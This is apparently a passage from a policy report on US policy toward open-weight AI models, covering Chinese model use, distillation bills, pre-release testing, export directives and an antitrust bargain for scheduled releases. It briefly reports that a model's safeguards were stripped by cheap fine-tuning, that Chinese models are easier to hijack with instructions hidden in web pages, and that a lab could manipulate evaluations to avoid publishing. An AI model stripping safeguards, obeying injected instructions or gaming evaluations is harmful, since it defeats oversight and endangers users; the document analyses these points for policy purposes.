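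How widely American companies use Chinese models depends on the measure. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that Chinese models had 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), which draws on interviews with executives, found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies that month. OpenRouter's customers choose between many models for each request, so they are probably more willing than most businesses to try a cheap one. Many American companies may use Chinese models, but only for a small share of their AI work.

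The committees' most important finding for American developers is that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance customers want. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the committees published their findings, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

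### What "Build the American Alternative" would do

The committees made 12 recommendations in five groups. The first group, "Build the American Alternative", responds to that finding. The committees want an American open-weight AI initiative. The chairmen also asked President Trump for two kinds of support, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report:

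- access to federal computing for American companies that develop open-weight models;
- an instruction to government agencies to use those companies' products, which the chairmen think would make private buyers more confident.

Free computing would help companies such as Reflection and Arcee most, and the government could require recipients to publish the resulting weights. Anthropic would gain nothing unless it published a model, and federal supercomputers could not replace the revenue it would lose by doing so.

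Agency purchases could do more because they bring in revenue after a model is finished, but their effect would depend on how the instruction is worded. If agencies only had to buy from companies that develop open-weight models, they could buy access to GPT-6, because OpenAI develops such models. Requiring models that run on government machines would not be enough either, since a closed lab could install one there under a confidential contract. To reward publication, agencies would have to buy support for a model whose weights anyone can download.

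Another federal policy might unintentionally help open models. In June the government told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 has few such limits. But a closed lab that wanted a contract could drop its limits, and it would give up much less by doing that than by publishing its weights.

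The committees' evidence on security complicates their case for an American alternative. They cite tests showing that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that its refusal rate could be cut from about 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. They also cite attacks on South Korean banks in September and October in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Safeguards would be just as easy to remove from an American open model with the same abilities. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, but nobody has yet found safeguards that reliably survive further training.

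### Keeping Chinese models out

The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. They would also bar the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A contractor could presumably still use Qwen in work for other customers. The 2018 law on Huawei went further and barred agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment at all. A similar rule for AI would affect a much larger part of the economy.

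Customers who lose access to Chinese models will replace them in different ways. Anysphere needs weights it can train extensively and build into its own product, so it would probably look for an American open model. A contractor that only needs to summarise documents could buy access to Claude or GPT-6.

Even if most customers chose open models, closed labs could gain more money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contractors use 10 trillion tokens a year from Chinese models and have to stop. If 40% of this use moves to a closed lab with a margin of $8 per million tokens, the lab gains

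4 million × $8 = $32 million a year.

The other 60% moves to an American open model, which hosts sell at a margin of 50 cents per million tokens. If the developer hosts a quarter of that use itself, it gains

6 million × 0.25 × $0.50 = $750,000 a year.

The closed lab gets fewer customers than the open developer but earns more than forty times as much. The open developer would earn more if agencies and contractors also paid it for installation and support.

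Restricting Chinese models beyond federal work could make the leading labs even less willing to publish their weights. Chinese open models provide much of the competition that pushes down closed labs' prices. Removing them from the American market would let those labs charge more, which would raise M, the margin they would lose by publishing. In the illustrative example from the Anthropic section, publishing the flagship cost the lab less than a quarter as much if rivals had already forced its price down. Limits on federal work alone would have a much smaller effect.

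Restrictions on Chinese models are more likely to encourage companies that trail the leaders. Reflection, Nvidia and Meta would face less competition from Qwen and Kimi, and their next open models might gain more users. But these companies already publish weights, and with less competition they could publish weaker models and still be the best choice available to a federal contractor. Uren argues that American companies will keep using Chinese models unless they have a good domestic alternative.

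In July White House officials were considering measures milder than a ban, including procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which retold an Axios report. The Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to a company. Zhipu's case suggests that listing would not block American access to the labs' technology, although the article says it effectively would. Zhipu is on the list, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in.

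By November, the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure might embarrass a company into switching to an American model, but that model could be either open or closed.

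Disclosure rules could also cover American open models trained on data from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines reportedly began fine-tuning Inkling with data from Kimi K2.5. If the government counted that as use of a Chinese model, a company that replaced Qwen with Inkling might still have to report using a Chinese model. The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, would be useful for security, since buyers of Composer 2 could have learned of Moonshot's role from Anysphere. But whoever compiled the list would likewise have to decide how far back to trace a model.

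Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. If he is right, disclosure will change little, and only a binding rule or a cheap American model will make most companies switch from Chinese models.

### The distillation bills

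The committees also want to penalize what they call illicit extraction, meaning distillation through fake accounts and other deception. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the problem. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns.

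H.R. 8283 is one of the bills that target the practice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it together with several export control bills, according to Pixelmind AI, which publishes machine-written news summaries. If such a law works, Chinese models will improve more slowly and put less pressure on American prices. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI protect their revenue from closed models and give them another reason not to publish their weights.

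A distillation law would also protect labs mainly while they kept their weights closed. A lab that hosts its model can look for suspicious accounts and give the government evidence, but it has no accounts to watch once a Chinese company has downloaded the weights. A licence could forbid distillation, but an American court would struggle to discover or stop it.

The effect on American open developers depends on what the law forbids. Penalties for fake accounts and stolen credentials would not affect ordinary research, and could help Reflection by slowing its Chinese competitors. A wider ban on training with another model's outputs would hurt companies that learn from stronger models, including American companies. It could also discourage companies from publishing their training data, because outsiders might find a closed model's answers in it.

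The committees also want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese labs. They cite a Forbes report that this trade is worth about $500 million a year. Limits on it would slow the development of both open and closed Chinese models, but would not by themselves give American labs a financial reason to publish their weights.

### Testing before release

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a classified benchmark for identifying models with advanced cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for their developers to give the government early access. Chatham House reports that companies were asked in the order to submit models for 30 days of testing before general release, a period reportedly cut from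 90 days after lobbying.

Most open developers could tolerate a 30-day delay, since the best closed score on Epoch's index has recently been rising by only a little over one point in that time. The test result could matter much more. If officials warned a company that its model was dangerous and criminals later used the published weights, victims could use the warning as evidence in court. That would raise L, the expected legal cost of publishing, even though the testing was voluntary. A closed lab that received the same warning could add filters, restrict access and still release the model.

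For now, the framework exempts open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering ending the exemption. They have not announced a change since. The exemption spares companies such as Meta and Nvidia some delay and uncertainty, but it is strange on safety grounds, because the government checks models that their developers can still withdraw but not open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Early access could be more useful for an open model, because it may be the only chance to fix vulnerable software before attackers get the weights.

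The administration has also kept the framework secret. In a lawsuit brought by the Protect Democracy Project, an advocacy group, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework, Bot Mutiny reports. Secrecy is a particular problem for a company deciding whether to train an open model, because the company could spend tens of millions of dollars without knowing which abilities officials would object to, and it would have fewer ways than a closed lab to satisfy them.

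### The export order that no open model could obey

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

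Anthropic could obey the directive because it controlled access to the models. It could switch them off, admit a few approved customers and later restore the service. A company that publishes weights cannot keep foreigners from downloading them or stop Americans from passing on copies. If the same rule applied to an open model, the company would have to get a worldwide licence or not publish the weights.

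American export rules generally do not cover software and information that anyone can freely obtain, so the company could argue that a public download needs no licence. Few companies would want to be the first to rely on that argument to release a model that the department considered dangerous.

The directive also showed how little protection the June order gave developers. The White House had stressed that nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing models. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department demanded a licence under export law. A start-up whose business depends on publishing weights has to consider that it could face a similar demand when its model is ready for release.

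So far the department has not applied the same reasoning to an American open model. It is not known to have objected to the release of Amazon's Ergo, which in Raschka's comparison is about as capable as the best closed models were on 9 June, three days before the directive. Ergo may be much weaker than Mythos or Fable at hacking, which general scores do not measure well. But American open models are approaching the level at which the government intervened in June, so companies will soon need to know whether a similar directive could apply to open models.

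### Whether to test open and closed models alike

*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, published by Brookings in August 2026, warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed American labs and leave the world market to other countries. It also opposes banning Chinese models, arguing that American tariffs on Chinese electric cars raised prices and reduced choice and innovation at home while Chinese companies came to dominate other markets.

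The comparison fits foreign markets well, since an American ban would not stop a bank in Brazil from downloading Qwen. It fits the United States less well, because buyers there would still have the world's best closed models. But they would pay more for them and have less reason to expect the labs that make them to publish weights.

Brookings also says that people who want restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. That claim was too strong even in August, and the government has since identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The model is therefore dangerous in the hands of attackers, but they would ignore an American ban, and the government's finding is not evidence that Airbnb endangers anyone by using Qwen to answer customers.

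Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, objects mainly to the secrecy of the testing framework. He told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. An open developer could accept this distinction, because it can do without seeing the test questions as long as it knows what happens if its model scores too high.

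Amodei and others who want equal testing have the better argument about the exemption, because a model's licence does not affect whether it can help attackers break into a hospital. But equal testing can still keep American weights closed if officials ignore what people can already download. If they compared models with those already available, an American model no more dangerous than Zhipu's could pass, while one as far ahead in cybersecurity as Astra would probably fail.

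### What the new Congress may do

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10152, promoting American open models | Passed by a subcommittee | Full committee, then both houses |
| Limits in federal contracts and critical infrastructure | Recommended by two committees | Congress or the White House |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | The administration |
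| H.R. 8283, on distillation | Advanced by a committee | Both houses |
| Voluntary testing | In force, with open weights exempt | The administration |
| Export directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lifted on 30 June | None, but the Commerce Department could issue another |

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has lapsed by then. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who led the investigation, will lose their chairmanships, although concern about Chinese AI is common in both parties. Congress could add limits on federal contracts to the annual defence bill, as it did with Huawei in 2018. That would be easier than passing a separate law.

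The new majority may take more interest in testing. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who worked with Jay Obernolte on the broader AI draft in June, has criticised the White House for keeping the framework secret. Democratic chairs could demand the document and hold hearings on the exemption. A bill to make testing mandatory would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The administration can act sooner than Congress. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a White House task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that an official in July left open the possibility of further executive action on open models, and that Reflection had recently pitched a new framework for them. Trump may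 be reluctant to restrict Chinese models after his friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in November. He could still order agencies to buy support for American models with published weights, which would not require him to confront China.

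## The antitrust bargain: legal protection in return for scheduled releases

Few of the measures before Congress would give Anthropic or OpenAI much reason to publish the weights of a flagship model. On 23 October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer that proposes a trade aimed directly at these labs. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can work together against distillation and other threats. Under the proposal, labs that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

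### Why rivals are wary of cooperating

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The government can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who can recover three times their losses if they win. Felstead (2025) lists limits on output, dividing up markets and sharing information as the main antitrust concerns when AI labs cooperate.

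Distillation is hard for a lab to fight alone, because a distiller that loses its accounts at Anthropic can open new ones at OpenAI. The labs could share information about suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of prompts. But Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

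Agreeing to delay a release is legally riskier than sharing information. Suppose three labs finish similar models, and each wants to sell only to trusted customers for the first three months so that Chinese labs have less time to copy them. If one lab sells to everybody, distillers can use that lab's model, so the delay works only if all three agree. But the agreement could look like an illegal limit on output. Just Security notes that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason.

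A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on whether a plan is legal, as ProMarket recommends. These reviews often take months, which is too slow when a distiller is active. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that in late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. An article in Lawfare adds that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company.

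Many of the people who describe this problem also want the exemption. The *Just Security* article, for example, was written by people who advised on the bill now before Congress. It does concede that rivalry also limits cooperation and that existing law probably allows some sharing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. Meserole's testimony about what the labs' lawyers fear makes the legal worry hard to dismiss entirely, but it doesn't establish what a court would forbid.

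### The exemption before Congress

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have asked for government action on this problem for years. In July 2026 the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and two members of the House introduced it there. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- sharing information or help to deal with listed security risks, including distillation by China, weapons development and loss of control over AI;
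- agreements to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing.

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. They would also need internal controls on how they used shared information. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. The sponsors modeled the bill on a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks.

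The U.S. Senate bill does not require anyone to publish weights, and it might even help labs agree to withhold them. Two labs could notify the Justice Department that they would both keep their weights private for three years because published models would help attackers. They would struggle to prove that profit played only an insubstantial part in their decision, but outsiders might never learn of the agreement because the bill keeps these notices secret. The bill's statement that it does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to information sharing, not to joint delays. This gives some support to critics cited by ProMarket, who suspect that labs use security as a pretext for not publishing their models.

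### Who would have to publish, and who would enforce it

Gupta, Fuller and Speer want regular releases because American ones are now voluntary and sporadic, so developers can't plan around them. They say the leading labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Under the trade, the labs would get help against distillation, and the public would get American models that any host could sell cheaply. The Manhattan Institute brief acknowledges that this is a market intervention but calls it "minimally impairing".

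The simplest way to put the trade into law would be to add a publication condition to the Schiff–Banks bill. But the bill covers any two organisations outside the federal government, including a university that warns a lab about stolen weights and has no flagship model to publish. The condition would therefore have to apply only to companies that sell frontier models. Even among those companies, the burden would be very uneven. Meta already publishes large models, so it would get the exemption for doing little more than it does now, while Anthropic would have to change its whole policy.

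The exemption could be used to enforce the release schedule, because under the bill a company that is sued has to show that it qualifies. A lab that missed a scheduled release could therefore lose its defence. But this threat is serious only if the cooperation would otherwise have been illegal, and much of it may be legal anyway. A lab could also benefit from a year of shared information and then refuse to publish. To prevent this, the law would have to remove the protection for past cooperation too, or require a separate payment for each missed release. A private plaintiff would probably enforce such a rule more aggressively than an administration friendly to the lab.

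### Taking GPT-5.5 through the schedule

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, shows how much depends on the delay between the first sale and publication. The table combines its dates with the invented lab from the Anthropic section, which lost $1.575 billion a year by publishing its flagship immediately and $97.5 million by publishing a year-old model. If the loss falls by the same proportion every month, then after d months it is

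$1,575 million × (97.5 / 1,575)^(d/12) a year,

so it halves about every three months.

| Delay | GPT-5.5's weights published | Illustrative yearly loss | Competing open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | April 2026 | $1,575 million | Only weaker ones |
| 3 months | July 2026 | $786 million | Kimi K3, about as good, comes out at about the same time |
| 6 months | October 2026 | $392 million | Kimi K3 |
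| 12 months | April 2027 | $98 million | Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both better |

The last column uses Raschka's comparison, in which Kimi K3 matched the best closed models of about April and Amazon's Ergo matched those of early June. With a three-month delay, developers would have had an American open model near the frontier more than four months before Ergo. With a six-month delay, GPT-5.5 would probably still have been the best American open model, but only until Ergo came out about six weeks later. With a one-year delay, hardly anyone would choose GPT-5.5 for its abilities.

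An American model could still be useful if it were no better than Kimi. The Manhattan Institute brief cites government tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. This matters to a company that lets an AI agent read its email. A predictable release date would also help, because a hospital could build a system on the paid model and know when it could move to its own copy. Some customers would buy sooner with that assurance, although others would wait for the free version.

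The length of the delay also affects how much the release would help Chinese labs. Meserole puts the American lead at four to six months. A Chinese lab would learn little from a year-old model, since its own would already be better. With a three-month delay, it would get the weights of a model as good as its own or better, and could distil it freely. A long delay therefore addresses the brief's concern about distillation, but makes the release less useful to everybody.

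### When a model fails its evaluation

GPT-5.5 might still have failed its evaluation in October, when its general abilities were no longer unusual. Kimi K3 had been far behind the leading American models in AISI's hacking tests, so an evaluator might have concluded that GPT-5.5 would help attackers do more than they already could. If open models catch up more slowly in hacking than in ordinary work, a model may become safe to publish only after most developers have stopped wanting it.

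A model's risks become easier to evaluate over time. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those of a frontier model may be unfamiliar. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) would allow open releases only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be "effectively mitigated".

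That standard is stricter than asking whether a model adds to what people can already download, and an old flagship could fail it indefinitely.

A developer might also object that testing the original weights reveals little about what the model could do after others modify it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* warns that such a test could be out of date within days. An evaluator can partly answer this by retraining the model for harmful uses before approving it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though nobody can anticipate every later improvement.

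The evaluator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. That default is risky for open weights, which nobody can withdraw. The bargain would need the opposite rule, that developers must wait until the evaluation is finished. But an underfunded evaluator could then keep weights closed by being slow. The administration's own testing framework could not yet fill the gap because, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unpublished in October.

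If a failed evaluation cancels the duty to publish, the trade also gives labs that want to keep their weights closed a reason to fail. A lab knows its model better than anyone and could deliberately show the evaluator every dangerous thing the model can do. A better rule would require the lab to publish its strongest model that does pass and to resubmit the failed one every few months.

That rule would also ensure that the public got something after a failure. Without it, people could still download foreign models but would have no new American one. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* notes that foreign models stay available whatever American policy is.

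### Deliberately weak releases

A lab could also pass the evaluation by publishing a weak model. The brief asks for "capable" versions of the labs' models, which could include smaller or modified ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss was useful but safely weaker than the company's flagship, so a lab could reasonably call a similar model capable. *Position* (2025) openly proposes a rule of this kind, which would require frontier labs to release small "analog" models. These would help researchers study how a lab's models work, but would be much less useful to a company that wants to replace Kimi.

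Congress could require the lab to publish exactly the weights it sold. That would be easy to check, but it would prevent the lab from removing dangerous skills first. If the lab may remove them, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it weakened the model for safety or to make the release less useful. An independent evaluator could compare the published version with the paid one on private tests of ordinary work and reject the release if it performed too far below the paid version. The evaluator would then be checking that the model was both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be useful, and some models might be unable to meet both conditions.

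### Is the exemption worth the price?

For a purely commercial lab, the exemption has to protect more profit than the releases cost. The hypothetical lab makes a margin of $1.6 billion a year on its flagship. For publication to be worthwhile, cooperation would have to save the lab about 6% of that margin if each release is delayed by a year, 24% if the delay is six months and 49% if it is three months.

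Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation costs them. The cost could be large if Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is right that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. But cooperation would stop only some distillation. If distillation cost a lab 10% of its margin and cooperation prevented half of that loss, the exemption would be worth 5% of its margin, slightly too little to make up for releasing the weights even after a one-year delay. A lab therefore seems most likely to accept the trade if the delay is long enough to make the model unattractive to developers.

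The labs might also get similar protection without publishing anything. The Schiff–Banks bill would provide it, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked the antitrust agencies in May for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Agency guidance would protect labs less than a law would, because it would not stop private lawsuits. Still, Congress can obtain releases in return for an exemption only if it is willing to deny the exemption to labs that won't agree to them.

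The trade would cost taxpayers little beyond the evaluations. Hedlin prefers a purchase commitment for open models and thinks it would take tens of billions of dollars, which could go to companies that want to publish. An antitrust exemption would cost the government less because the labs would bear most of the expense, but they might turn it down for that reason.

### Should security depend on publication?

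If sharing information about distillation makes the country safer, it does so whether or not Anthropic publishes an old Claude. The same is true of sharing a warning about a stolen model or a new way to make pathogens, and Congress would not want a lab's lawyers to hold up such a warning because a scheduled release was late. If the release requirement drove one large lab away, it could weaken security for the others too, because distillers would move to the lab that wasn't sharing information.

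Gupta, Fuller and Speer have a stronger case where cooperation reduces competition. They describe the two sides of their trade as complementary because one serves security and the other serves competition. A joint delay can keep prices high and rivals out even if the labs have good reasons for it, so asking them for some competition in return is fair.

Congress could therefore split the exemption, which the bill's structure makes easy. Companies could share security information without conditions, but a lab that joined an agreement to delay or limit releases would have to publish an older model that had passed its evaluation. This would protect the most urgent cooperation but weaken the incentive to publish, since labs that cared mainly about distillation could get much of what they want without releasing a model. I think the split is still worthwhile, because the public loses more if labs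 stop warning each other than if one old model stays closed.

### Liability, copyright and state laws

Other legal incentives would make publishing less risky rather than offer something in exchange for it. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner argues that the government should not make developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build". The issue came up in 2024 with California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from the models and some altered copies, but the governor vetoed the bill.

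A limit on liability could matter a good deal for old models, because even a small chance of a huge legal bill can deter a lab more than the sales it would lose by publishing one. But Amodei's safety objection to open weights is that developers lose control of them, and OpenAI told the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency that offering its flagship models only through its own services had let it reduce risks it discovered after release. A liability limit would protect a lab from lawsuits but would not restore that control.

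Legal protection could also make labs less careful. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other safety duties. Narrower protection could cover only developers who passed an independent evaluation and disclosed what they knew about the model's dangers. A developer that hid a bad result would still be liable.

In August, Zuckerberg asked for clearer copyright rules, among other things. Such rules could save American labs a lot of money, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books suggests, but they would help closed models just as much. To reward publication, Congress would have to limit the protection to claims about published models, such as a claim that the weights contain copied text. Fear of copyright claims is a better explanation for why a company might hide its training data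 than for why Anthropic and OpenAI withhold weights, since neither has given it as a main reason.

State safety laws offer even less to bargain with. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar duties. Both cover open and closed models, so neither singles out open weights for penalties, as the laws Brookings warns about would. Reporting incidents is harder for open developers, who can't see what happens on other people's machines, so a state could reasonably require them to report only the incidents they know about. Exempting open releases altogether would save a large lab some paperwork and the risk of fines, which in California are at most $1 million per violation. Those savings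 are tiny compared with the revenue from a flagship model, and the exemption would remove public reporting for models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.
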